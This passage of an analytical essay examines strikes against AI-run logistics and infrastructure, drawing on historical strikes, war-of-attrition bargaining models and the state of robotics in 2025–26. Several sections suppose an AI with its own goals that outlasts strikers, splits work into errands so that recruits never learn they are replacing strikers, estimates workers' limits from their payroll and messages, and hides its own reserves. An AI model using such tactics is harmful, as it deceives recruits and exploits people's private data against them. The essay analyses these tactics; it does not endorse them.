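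Outdoor repairs suffered much more. POTs and PANs' *Telecom Strikes*, a recollection by someone who stood in as an operator, describes storms around St. Louis almost as soon as the strike began. Managers sent out to do repairs fell behind immediately, and the backlog grew every day even as they got better at the work. Strikers in Texas offered to do emergency work without pay if Hurricane Alicia came ashore, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Telephone strike talks* (1983).

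The 22-day strike was too short to show how long the network could have lasted. When telephone workers struck again in 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Limits Strikers' Clout* (1989) predicted that most services would run normally for at least a month and possibly much longer. It predicted delays to repairs and installations from the start, and wider problems if maintenance fell far enough behind. The forecast was made early in the strike, and its accuracy probably varied from place to place, since a single hailstorm could have brought on the problems sooner.

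The 1983 strikers won raises totaling about 16%, even though most callers barely noticed the strike. Job security and retraining also became important issues in the settlement. But AT&T was due to split into separate companies the following January and had its own reasons to settle, so it is hard to attribute the raises to the repair backlog.

American refinery workers struck for about three months in 1980, but supervisors kept most refineries running. A few people at a time can run a refinery's controls, and a company can usually put off some maintenance for a season.

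The controllers and the telephone workers lost leverage in different ways. Air traffic fell sharply on the first day and then recovered, so the worst was soon over for the government. The AT&T strike had almost no effect on the first day, but the damage grew. The technicians in the logistics network are more like the telephone repairers.

### Software that helps an employer through a strike

Computers can also help an employer move work away from strikers or prepare other people to do it. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found that employers used computers to recruit replacements, reroute orders and make the replacements' work easier. The documents mostly give the workers' side. The researchers did not search for employers' statements, and the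 first author had taken part in the Boston University campaign.

Amazon relied on rerouting when workers at eight of its American sites struck during the 2024 holiday season. It told the press that packages would arrive on time because it could shift orders between hubs. Reiber and colleagues do not measure how many arrived late, but they cite research on a German strike in which Amazon's ability to move orders also kept workers from disrupting its business. The logistics network's AI could do the same if only one sorting center stopped. It would need spare capacity elsewhere and workers there willing to handle the diverted parcels, much as Thatcher's government needed the Nottinghamshire pits.

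Graduate instructors at Boston University went on strike in 2024, and the university reportedly locked some of them out of their own course sites. The sites ran on an ordinary system for storing course materials and grades. Because the materials were on the university's servers, it could immediately give replacement instructors access to them. Some instructors had removed their materials to prevent this. Reiber and colleagues are confident that the system helped replacements, though the details remain unclear.

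In a leaked email, the university's administrators also suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments. The university denied any intention of replacing strikers with AI, and Reiber and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. They suspect that in most other disputes, an employer who could replace strikers with AI would have done so well before a walkout. Their three cases could not test this conjecture, but it is plausible. Software that can do a job cheaply saves money every week, so few employers would wait for a strike to use it.

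The conjecture is weaker where a substitute is not good enough for normal use. During a strike, customers may tolerate automated feedback that they would refuse in an ordinary term, just as passengers in 1981 tolerated fewer flights. A union contract may also keep an employer from using software that already works. In either case, the employer has a substitute that workers have never seen used and may fail to account for.

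### Unskilled people with cameras and earpieces

AI could make the most difference by telling untrained people what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, calls this AI-directed human labor. Workers would carry sensors, such as phone cameras and microphones. The AI would watch and advise each person as they worked, improve the overall process and coordinate large projects. This requires better AI but not better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories.

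The note estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose desk jobs AI has taken move into manual work |

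The three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It describes the note as rough and says it has limited confidence in the methods. The figures come from differences among existing workers and firms, not from trials of AI guidance. The factors may also overlap, because the best firms probably employ many of the best workers. Top firms also often have better machines, which instructions can't provide.

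If the estimate were right, strikers would have much less leverage. The first two factors would raise output per worker about sixfold, so an AI could maintain its old output with one worker in six. The third factor would add a large number of people who have just lost their jobs and may be willing to replace strikers. But these figures are averages over all physical work, and some jobs would gain less than others. Good advice might let one person pack six times as many boxes, but a power-line worker would still have to work on one pylon at a time.

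For an employer facing a strike, the time saved on training might matter more than the extra output. The FAA had 45,000 applicants within a month but could not use them for a long time. If guidance had made recruits useful within days, they could have filled in for the strikers, and the FAA would have needed far fewer supervisors to do so.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Whether guidance could be that good depends partly on how much the AI knows about the job. In their debate on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but have never put into words. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to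 avoid a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it lacked by reading the textbooks, trying things and learning efficiently from the results. It might do the job badly at first and then improve.

Lee questions how profitable the training would be. He suspects that the routine tasks in chip plants are mostly automated already, and that people are there largely to fix machines when they break. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not make the plant run faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want many more chips than existing plants can make, so there will be strong pressure to expand production. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he wonders whether unwritten expertise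 is what makes them hard to build.

A strike makes both of Cotra's replies harder to rely on. The training would have to be finished before the walkout, and it is likely to be most advanced for valuable jobs that many people do in similar ways. An AI has less reason to study the one mechanic who looks after an old pump. Learning by trial and error takes time and equipment that can survive the errors. A novice who jams a conveyor can clear it and try again, but a mistake on a high-voltage line could kill the novice or destroy a transformer.

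Workers may also have some control over what the AI learns. Technicians who wear cameras every day could be giving it the knowledge to guide their replacements, as the Boston instructors did when they put their courses on the university's servers. The technicians would do better to bargain over those recordings before a dispute than to try to withdraw them during one. But refusing to wear cameras at all may give the employer a reason to replace them sooner.

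Lee does not think tacit knowledge would protect workers forever. He can imagine an AI running a whole society by directing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hopes people would not put up with it.

### Replacements who never meet the strikers

An AI looking for people to direct could recruit them through existing apps for short jobs. During the 2024 strike, Amazon reportedly used Flex, its app for drivers with their own cars, to find replacements. Reiber and colleagues think Amazon probably did not tell these drivers about the strike. During some earlier hotel strikes, employers used a similar app, and workers learned only on arrival that they were replacing strikers.

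An AI that hired people directly could hide even more. It might divide a repair into small errands, asking one person to deliver a part, another to photograph a panel and a third to tighten some bolts. None of them would need to know what the repair was for, and if enough people could do each errand, they would undercut one another on pay. This method suits work that divides easily, but not a turbine repair, where someone has to notice if the previous person fitted the wrong bolt.

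Reiber and colleagues suggest apps that warn gig workers when a job would replace strikers. A picket line can already provide some of this warning, but only where replacements have to pass it.

Remote operators do not have to cross a picket line. A person in another country could drive a crane or a repair machine over a video link, and the machine would not need the judgment of an autonomous robot. The FAA did something comparable in 1981 when it transferred airspace from control centers with many strikers to centers with fewer. Controllers could take over distant airspace because they already worked by radar and radio.

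Few maintenance jobs are like that. The machine has to be on site before the strike begins, and someone nearby has to keep it charged, free it when it gets stuck and repair it. Remote operators can also refuse to work, though they may never have met the strikers and may live where pay is much lower. An AI could hire them in several countries so that no single union or government could get them all to stop work.

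### Which strikers are hardest to replace

The table sets out which strikers each method can replace. It assumes that the employer prepared before the strike, as the FAA did.

| Substitute | Strikers it can replace | Strikers it replaces badly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and former workers | Skilled staff, for weeks or months | Large crews, or crews whose supervisors have never done the job |
| Soldiers | Drivers, guards and trades that the armed forces also have | Operators of unfamiliar plants, such as Northern Ireland's power stations |
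| Automation watched by a few managers | People who run routine processes | Repairers and installers |
| Rerouting to other sites | Workers at one of several similar sites | Workers at a chokepoint, or at all the sites at once |
| AI-directed novices | People who do common, well-recorded tasks where mistakes are cheap | Experts on unusual or dangerous equipment |
| Remote operators | People who already work through screens and controls | People who have to touch the equipment |

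Technicians who repair unusual equipment by hand are the hardest to replace by any of these methods, but their absence may have little effect at first, as with the signal workers at CPKC. They have the most leverage when something important has already broken or a storm is likely to break it.

A strike against an AI-run system would be easier to break if even one of the strikers' colleagues helped the employer. In the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike, a controller who stayed at work could direct only the aircraft in one piece of airspace, and the FAA brought back retired controllers partly to train others. Through cameras and earpieces, one retired turbine mechanic could answer questions from novices at dozens of power stations, while the AI gave routine instructions and stored every answer.

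## Strikes as wars of attrition

If everyone knew how long a struck system could run without its workers, there might be no reason to strike. In the logistics network, the technicians were due to get 35 units and the AI 65. If they reached the same terms after a strike that cost each of them 5 units, they would end with 30 and 60, so both would have done better to agree on the first day. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after the British economist John Hicks. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan's version: if a theory could predict a strike and its outcome, the two sides could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the cost.

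The paradox doesn't weaken the threat of a strike, which can improve workers' terms without anyone stopping work. But it means an actual strike needs further explanation. As Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) note in *Why Are There Strikes?*, Hicks blamed most strikes on faulty negotiation. He also suggested that a strike might happen because a union wanted to keep a reputation for toughness, or because one side knew something the other did not. Since the 1980s, most economic models of strikes have relied on this kind of hidden information.

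### How long a test of endurance lasts

In 1974, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition as a model of animals fighting over territory. Two sides want a prize that only one can have. Each side's losses grow at a constant rate for as long as the fight lasts. The first to give in loses the prize, and neither side recovers its losses. In a strike over pay, the prize is the difference between the wage the workers demand and the wage the employer offers.

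Suppose the disputed raise is worth 60 to the workers and avoiding it is worth 90 to the employer, perhaps because other crews would demand the same raise. Each day of the strike costs the workers 1 and the employer 3. Both sides know all these numbers.

For the strike to last any time, each side must be equally willing to continue or stop. For the workers, one more day costs 1 and brings some chance of winning 60. These balance if the employer's chance of giving in is 1/60 a day. For the employer, one more day costs 3 and brings some chance of winning 90, so the workers' chance of giving in must be 3/90, or 1/30, a day. In this solution, called a mixed equilibrium, each side's daily chance of giving in equals the other side's daily cost divided by the other side's prize.

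| | Workers | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each day | 1 | 3 |
| Value of the prize | 60 | 90 |
| Daily cost as a share of the prize | 1/60 | 1/30 |
| Daily rate of giving in | 1/30 | 1/60 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two rates add up to 1/20, so the strike lasts 20 days on average. The workers win if the employer gives in first, which happens one time in three. They therefore expect to win 20, and the average strike costs them 20. The employer expects to win 60 and spend 60, so on average neither side gains by fighting.

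The employer loses a larger share of its prize each day than the workers do of theirs, yet it wins twice as often. This is because each side's rate of giving in depends on what keeps the other side willing to fight, not on its own costs. If a bigger strike fund halved the workers' daily cost, the employer would give in at a rate of only 1/120 a day, and the workers would win one time in five instead of one in three.

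Besides the mixed equilibrium, the game has equilibria in which one side gives in at once. Workers should return immediately if they are sure the employer will never give in, and the employer should settle immediately if it is sure the workers never will. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that such equilibria always exist. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) finds that they are the only equilibria left when costs vary randomly and the two sides get different payoffs from quitting. Both conditions are likely in a real strike, so the 20-day average from the mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast even when the costs and prizes are estimated correctly.

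### Stubborn opponents and hidden costs

A small chance that the other side is stubborn can reverse the odd result. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989) gave each player some chance of following a fixed, irrational strategy. They found that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player (for example, the more impatient one) gives in immediately.

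In the example, suppose each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, meaning that it will never give in. As the strike continues, each side grows more convinced that the other is stubborn. If the workers give in at a rate of 1/30 a day, only stubborn workers would still be out after about 138 days, and an ordinary employer would have no reason to fight on. But at its own rate of 1/60 a day, an ordinary employer would need 276 days to finish giving in. It can finish by day 138 only if it usually gives in at the very start. It does so 90% of the time, and the workers win about 93% of the time instead of a third. If the chance of stubbornness is only one in 10,000, the employer gives in at once 99% of the time.

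Hidden costs can also make the result more sensible. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms trying to outlast each other in a market, where each knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs. In a strike of this kind, each side has its own limit, and a side that loses less each day holds out longer, so a larger strike fund helps the workers, as one would expect. The outcome looks random to outsiders only because they can't see the costs.

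The two sides' beliefs about each other can matter more than their actual costs. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) studies fights in which one side appears weaker in advance. If there is a tiny chance that a player cannot quit, or a very distant deadline, the side that appears weaker almost always gives in at once, even if it values the prize more. With a nearer deadline, it gives in quickly but not always instantly. In one example, the player that appears weaker has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than its opponent does, but only a 15% chance of winning.

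A theory in which one side gives in at once cannot explain a ten-month strike. Myatt suggests that a side that looks weak may fight for a while, hoping to change its opponent's mind. A one-day warning strike, like the one at the German ports, could do this at little cost.

### When both sides know who will run out first

Now suppose both sides know that the workers' strike fund will run out on day 40 and the employer's stocks on day 60. The workers will have to return by day 40. The employer would accept up to 30 more days of strike to be sure of winning, since 30 days at 3 a day cost as much as the prize is worth. From day 10, it would therefore certainly wait for the fund to run out. The workers can work this out too, so they have no reason to stay out beyond day 10. The employer would then also wait out the first 10 days, which would cost it only 30, so the workers should give in at the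 start.

The same reasoning applies if the fund lasts 400 days and the stocks last 420, because it works back from the end 30 days at a time. But over such a long period, both sides are unlikely to be so sure of the dates or of each other's reasoning. Strike funds can receive donations, and an employer may find new supplies. In the British miners' strike of 1984–85, the government's coal would have run out if every pit had stopped, so the strikers had some reason to think they could outlast the government.

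Workers who give in still get the employer's last offer, because the prize is only the part of the pay that the two sides dispute. If the employer needs their work badly, that offer may already be good.

### Strikes that reveal what an employer can pay

In a war of attrition, one side wins everything in dispute. Many strikes end in a compromise, and screening models may describe these better. In these models, the union doesn't know how profitable the firm is and uses the strike to find out.

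Suppose an employer is equally likely to be profitable or struggling. Each week of a strike costs a profitable employer 5, a struggling one 2 and the workers 1. The union demands a raise worth 20 over the contract, but would accept 12 after a two-week strike. A profitable employer pays the 20, because waiting would cost it 10 in strike losses plus the raise of 12, or 22 in all. A struggling employer waits, because it would lose only 4 in the strike and then pay 12, or 16 in all. On average the union gets 15 after subtracting the workers' losses, compared with 12 if it had asked for 12 at the start.

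The plan works only if the union really will wait two weeks. When the employer refuses on the first day, the union learns that the employer is struggling and would do better to ask for 12 immediately. A profitable employer could foresee this and refuse on the first day too. Chun and colleagues explain that in these models, both the strike and the raise shrink to almost nothing as the time between offers gets shorter. An AI that can answer a new demand within seconds might therefore be a harder opponent than a board that meets once a month. Workers could restore the delay by requiring a ballot of all members before their negotiators changed the demand.

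Struggling employers could also avoid some strikes by opening their accounts to the union. If the least profitable firms did this, workers would suspect that any firm that refused was doing better, and more firms would have to open theirs. Sharing accounts might be easier for an AI-run system, whose records are already digital, but workers would need a way to check that the records were complete.

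### Evidence from strike records

The models make different predictions about how long strikes last and how they end. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compared such predictions with findings from American and Canadian studies. If strikes reveal an employer's profits, longer strikes should end with lower wages, because only struggling firms hold out. *Strikes and Wages* (Card, 1990) tested this on a large sample of labor contracts, and its working-paper version reports no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes.

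The war of attrition better explains one pattern in how strikes end. Chun and colleagues note that in many datasets, the longer a strike has lasted, the less likely it is to end in any given week. A model with hidden costs can explain this because sides with high costs give up early, so the strikes that remain are between sides that can hold out longer. In the simple version with known costs, the settlement rate stays at 1/20 a day however long the strike has lasted, so it can't explain the pattern.

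Geraghty and Wiseman (2007), in *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, tested the hidden-cost model on 1,108 American strikes from 1881 to 1886 and found the patterns it predicts. Workers won more often when unskilled jobs nearby paid well, the weather was warm, and a larger share of the workforce joined. They won less often when local unemployment was high. Strikes lasted longer when more money was at stake and when the two sides were evenly matched.

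The wages in these strikes do not fit screening well. For the first 300 days of a strike, each extra day went with a drop of less than 0.14 cents in the daily wage afterward. At that rate, an average firm would have needed more than 16 months of lower wages to recover one day's lost output. Few firms would have held out for so little if they could have ended the strike by paying slightly more.

Support for the war of attrition model is still limited. Geraghty and Wiseman often used local averages because they had no figures for individual firms. They also assumed that firms with more capital per worker lose less in a strike. If such firms lose more, perhaps because idle machinery is expensive, this part of the evidence would count against the model.

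One of the decade's long strikes shows how both sides could misjudge each other. In June 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley refused a wage cut. The owners expected them to give in soon and did nothing for two weeks, but the strike lasted almost ten months. Replacement workers produced less than half as much coal as the regular miners and earned the owners no profit, but the miners eventually returned on the owners' terms.

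Strikes later became less like wars of attrition. Fewer than 9% ended in compromise between 1881 and 1885, compared with 36% between 1938 and 1941. Geraghty and Wiseman attribute the earlier pattern to distrust of the other side's promises, a lack of impartial arbitration and small profits to share.

An AI with its own goals could bring these conditions back. Courts might be unable to make it keep a promise or accept an arbitrator's decision. An agreement might produce a large gain to share at first, but that gain would shrink as robots improved, as it did in the logistics example, from 50 units to 20. An AI system run for owners under ordinary labor law would have more ways to reach a compromise.

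### Whether an AI is more patient than people

An AI needs no food or rent, but a stoppage can still deprive it of things it wants. Its machines wear out, its supplies run down, and rivals may take its customers or pull ahead in other ways. In the model, how long each side holds out depends on its daily losses compared with the value of winning. The AI's daily losses may be large, so it would not necessarily outlast the strikers.

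Each side's losses will probably change over time, rather than stay constant as in the simple model. Workers can often live on savings and strike pay for some weeks, after which each day becomes much harder. An AI that has lost its maintenance technicians may lose little until its spare parts run out, so it can wait at first to see whether the workers give up. A strike by such technicians is likely to last at least until breakdowns begin to mount, unless the AI expects them and wants to settle first.

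Workers may also want more from a strike than higher pay. Chun and colleagues model solidarity as a benefit workers get from identifying with their union, which a strike can increase. As more workers join, the strike becomes more likely to succeed, which attracts others. An AI that counted only lost wages would then underestimate how long people would stay out. Public pressure can help strikers too, at least against human owners.

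Even if an AI does care more about the distant future, this won't necessarily make it more willing to settle. Chun and colleagues describe a model in which a union and a firm spend money before every contract to prepare for a possible strike. If the union loses a strike, it dissolves, and nobody has to pay for these preparations again. The two sides can find a settlement that both prefer to a strike only if

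2*C* ≥ δ(1 − λ)*e*/(1 − δ),

where *C* is what a strike costs each side, *e* is their combined spending on preparations for each contract, and λ is the union's chance of winning. The discount factor δ is how much they value a unit of money in the next contract compared with one now.

Suppose a strike costs each side 8, preparations cost 2 in total, and the union has an even chance of winning. The left side is 16. With δ at 0.9, the right side is 9, so they can settle. With δ at 0.95, the right side is 19, and they fight. Greater patience makes a strike more likely because both sides give more weight to the benefits of winning for good. The model assumes both sides are equally patient, but an AI expecting to run its warehouses for decades would have a similar reason to try to break a union now.

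A reputation for toughness may also be worth more to an AI that runs hundreds of warehouses than to a crew that bargains only for itself. The AI may expect every crew to learn of a concession at one warehouse, which makes winning each strike more valuable to it. Unions have a similar motive, though, and Hicks thought that able leaders would strike occasionally because "weapons grow rusty if unused."

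Workers might find it hard to judge whether an AI could wait almost indefinitely. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that hidden information alone allows many equilibria. Adding a chance that opponents are stubborn leaves only one equilibrium, provided there is an upper limit to how much a player might value the prize relative to its daily cost of waiting. If an AI's daily cost might be close to zero, there may be no such limit, and the theory cannot be used to determine which side should give in.

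### Robots that arrive during the strike

In the earlier example, suppose robots that can replace the strikers might arrive on any day. If they do, the employer gets its prize of 90 without conceding anything. If the chance of this is 1 in 30 each day, waiting one more day brings the employer an expected gain of 3, which equals the cost of that day. If the chance is higher, the employer should wait even if it is sure the workers will never give in. Workers who knew this would do best to settle immediately.

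If the robots are a year away on average, waiting another day brings the employer an expected gain of about 0.25, a twelfth of the 3 it loses that day, so the robots have little effect on a strike that lasts a few weeks. The employer's daily loss matters as much as when the robots are expected. An employer losing 9 a day instead of 3 would wait for robots only if it expected them within about 10 days.

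Robots may also arrive gradually, each reducing the employer's losses a little. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, study strikes in which the costs change as the employer hires replacements, strikers find temporary jobs, and stocks or strike funds run out. They find that the wage depends mostly on what each side could do in the long run. By this reasoning, the wage that workers get in the first month of a strike could be lower if robots are due in the third month, or higher if spare parts are due to run out then.

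Cramton and Tracy also find that disputes last longer when their costs rise over time. A strike by maintenance technicians fits this description if breakdowns accumulate and no robots are coming. If the robots have a reliable delivery date, however, waiting favors the employer from the start.

### An AI that can predict when workers will give in

An AI with access to payroll records, messages and loan payments might be able to estimate how long each striker could go without wages. If its estimates were exact and it could last longer than the strikers, they would be in the position of the union with the 40-day fund. Once workers realized this, they would have little reason to strike.

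A less exact estimate of the workers' limit could also hurt them. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger, because an opponent has to allow for the chance that the player is willing to fight for a very long time. If the AI could rule out that chance, the workers would lose some of their strength, even if its estimate of their average limit stayed the same.

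Workers may be able to predict the AI's limit too. Technicians often know how much fuel is in the tanks and how many spare pumps are left. If they could show that the network would fail in three weeks and that their strike fund would last eight, the AI should settle before the strike began. The workers would be in the weakest position if the AI knew their limit and could hide its own, for example by keeping spare parts at a site where none of the workers were employed.

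Workers also have some control over how long they can hold out. Before a textile strike in Fall River, Massachusetts, in 1881, organizers obtained promises of outside aid and arranged supplies of coal, flour and groceries, as Geraghty and Wiseman describe. If strikers had similar help, their bank balances would be a poor guide to when they had to return to work. The AI would have to predict how much other people would give, and those people might not decide until the strike was under way.

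## What robots can and cannot do in place of workers

Robots bought to replace strikers may arrive on time and still be unable to do the work. A robot that repairs conveyors for the logistics network, for example, needs enough dexterity to start a bolt and reconnect a cable. It has to cope with unfamiliar situations, such as a jam caused by a burst bag of rice. It must work for thousands of hours without breaking down or damaging the conveyor, and when it does break down, someone must be able to repair it quickly. Each job it completes also has to be cheap enough to justify buying the robot.

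A robot is immature for a job if it fails even one of these five requirements. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) mentions a robot made by his former company that had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down. That is almost 18 years of full-time work for a person, but industrial robots mostly repeat motions that engineers have planned. Humanoid robots can attempt more kinds of work, but Brooks says their batteries last minutes rather than hours and they need help getting up after a fall.

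Repair can be as important as durability. In his debate with Cotra on self-sufficient AI, Lee argues that nobody could make money from a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could cope by constantly replacing them.

The cost of a completed job depends heavily on how often the robot fails. In an invented example, a robot costs $15 an hour to own and run and attempts six repairs an hour, and a person charges $10 to fix each failure. If half the attempts fail, each completed repair costs $7.50. If one in ten fails, each costs $3.50. A technician who charges $5 per repair is cheaper than the robot at the higher failure rate but not at the lower one. During a strike, the employer might be willing to pay $7.50 to keep a conveyor running, but the people who could fix the robot's failures might be on strike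 too.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as unlocking a door with a key and turning a sock inside out. He expected the challenges to take years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Within months, Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, had completed 11 of them.

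Robots that could complete a challenge still failed at it often. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task, on average. For most tasks, the company had collected less than nine hours of new training data. A supervisor could record that much in a couple of days, so an employer might start preparing a robot to do strikers' work after they walk out. But a robot that succeeds only half the time would need someone nearby to step in when it fails.

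*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model from the same company in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robots had to follow three to six instructions in a row for tasks such as tidying objects and cleaning up spills. They followed a high proportion of the instructions and did much better than robots running two earlier models. This is good evidence that robots can work in unfamiliar rooms, though people had already divided each job into steps.

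The researchers also had the model fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, for which they had collected no laundry data. It got about as far as ten remote operators who averaged 375 hours of practice with robots but were trying the task on those arms for the first time. Because the operators had to use the same clumsy arms, the result does not show that the robot can fold as well as a person using their own hands.

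People can also teach the model by talking it through a task. Ai and colleagues coached it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, then used recordings of such coaching to train it to give itself the instructions. On several new tasks, the model did almost as well alone as with a live coach. A retired mechanic who agreed to help an employer might therefore be able to coach both novices and robots, provided the robots could already perform the individual movements.

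Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind, and Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, also combine high-level reasoning with fast control of movement. But videos of such systems can be misleading. Brooks complains that humanoid companies' videos show robots handling objects on their own, but that people operate the robots remotely in live demonstrations. In one such demonstration, for *The Wall Street Journal*, an operator in a virtual-reality headset made a humanoid load a dishwasher and fold laundry. Remote operation shows what the robot's body can do, but it still takes a person's working time.

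Robots in regular commercial use are a better guide to how much human help robots need. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two businesses that use its models. In a warehouse, a robot built by Ultra packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a packing rate of 165 items an hour, and says that a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics ran by itself 92% of the time at a San Francisco business. These figures come from companies that sell the technology and include no comparison with human packers or folders.

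If Ultra's figure is a share of working time, as Weave's is, people controlled the packing robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One helper could then look after up to 28 robots, as long as no two needed help at once. If that helper went on strike, all 28 could eventually stop, which would give one person as much leverage as a whole crew. But the helper works remotely, so the employer could look for a replacement in any country.

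### Whether robots need a sense of touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies were training their robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to teach robots manual skills from videos of people at work. A video can record where a person's fingers go, but not what they feel or how hard they press.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks illustrates their importance with an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled and took four times as long.

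Brooks thinks more video will not be enough to train robots, because nobody can record touch, store it and play it back as they can with sound. Supporters of learning from video can point out that AI learned to recognize speech, label images and write text from huge collections of examples, without people explaining how. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put those examples into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, usually divide sound into frequency bands, using techniques engineers developed to send intelligible speech over telephone lines.

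Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. Their models generally learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. No one has yet built jointed robot fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although he allows that it may improve markedly.

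Binder's breakdown of physical work found that a third of it needs movement and manual dexterity. He agrees that robot hands are far inferior to human ones, but thinks this matters little for most production. People farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. Engineers can also attach a welding torch directly to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need to hold it.

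The match experiment supports both sides. The woman with numb fingertips was slow and clumsy, but she lit the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could do about as much by working all 168 hours of the week as the person does in 40. But the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand, could sense the forces in her muscles, and had a human brain to work out what had gone wrong. Today's robots have little sense of touch or force, and only part of a person's ability to diagnose mistakes.

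Robots' progress on Holson's challenges weakens Brooks's case somewhat. Brooks had cited the challenges as examples of ordinary dexterity that humanoids lacked, but Physical Intelligence then completed most of them with cameras and simple grippers. One task it failed was peeling an orange without a tool, which Holson, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, had called "super tricky" because the fingertips have to be both forceful and precise. In April 2026, a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed that its robot had peeled oranges with its hands alone, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Holson has since published a harder set, which robots had not completed when Binder wrote.

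None of these tasks involves heavy tools or working by feel inside a machine. Binder is least confident about jobs such as fastening a bolt inside a cabinet, joining a connector behind a flange, and routing cables, which bend unpredictably. He guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of tasks.

He expects engineers to remove many of these tasks by redesigning equipment. A faulty part could sit in a module that a robot pulls out and replaces, so that the delicate repair can be done at a workbench. Data centers and aircraft maintenance already use this approach. It works much better for a new factory than for a power station built in 1985, where the pumps, pipes and cable runs suit human hands. Strikers' leverage over the next few years depends largely on equipment already in place.

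### Jobs that matter in a strike

Robots have made the most progress in moving things along routes or around sites that people have prepared. They are much weaker at repairs.

| Job | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Carry taxi passengers without a driver in more than ten American cities | Advise confused cars, close doors, clean and charge the cars |
| Mining | Haul ore in driverless trucks | Maintain the trucks and other machinery |
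| Loading ships | Lift and stack containers with cranes that have no one in the cab | Secure containers on deck with rods and locks |
| Power-line repair | Inspect lines from drones and lift crews into position | Remove damaged parts, then join and tension new cable |
| Plant maintenance | Monitor equipment and detect many faults | Reach the faulty part and repair or replace it |

Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi service, has shown that machines can do a skilled job in public, among people who behave unpredictably. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that its cars still rely on three groups of people. Customer agents take reports from passengers, remote staff advise cars that don't know what to do, and gig workers go out to fix simple physical problems. A gig worker can earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

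On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they asked for help faster than staff could respond. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service.

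A fleet can therefore need more human help in an emergency than the average suggests. One helper can support 28 robots well until all 28 get confused at once. A strike at a power station might cause this, so power workers could disrupt driverless taxis even if the taxis' own support staff stayed at work. But Waymo responded to the blackout by changing its software so that the cars would need less advice, and workers may not be able to use the same weakness twice.

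Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Lee notes that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Whether an employer still needs a driver in the vehicle can depend on those remaining cases.

Driverless haul trucks have an easier job because a mine can keep pedestrians and ordinary traffic off their routes. Once they replace a mine's drivers, any strike there depends more on the mechanics.

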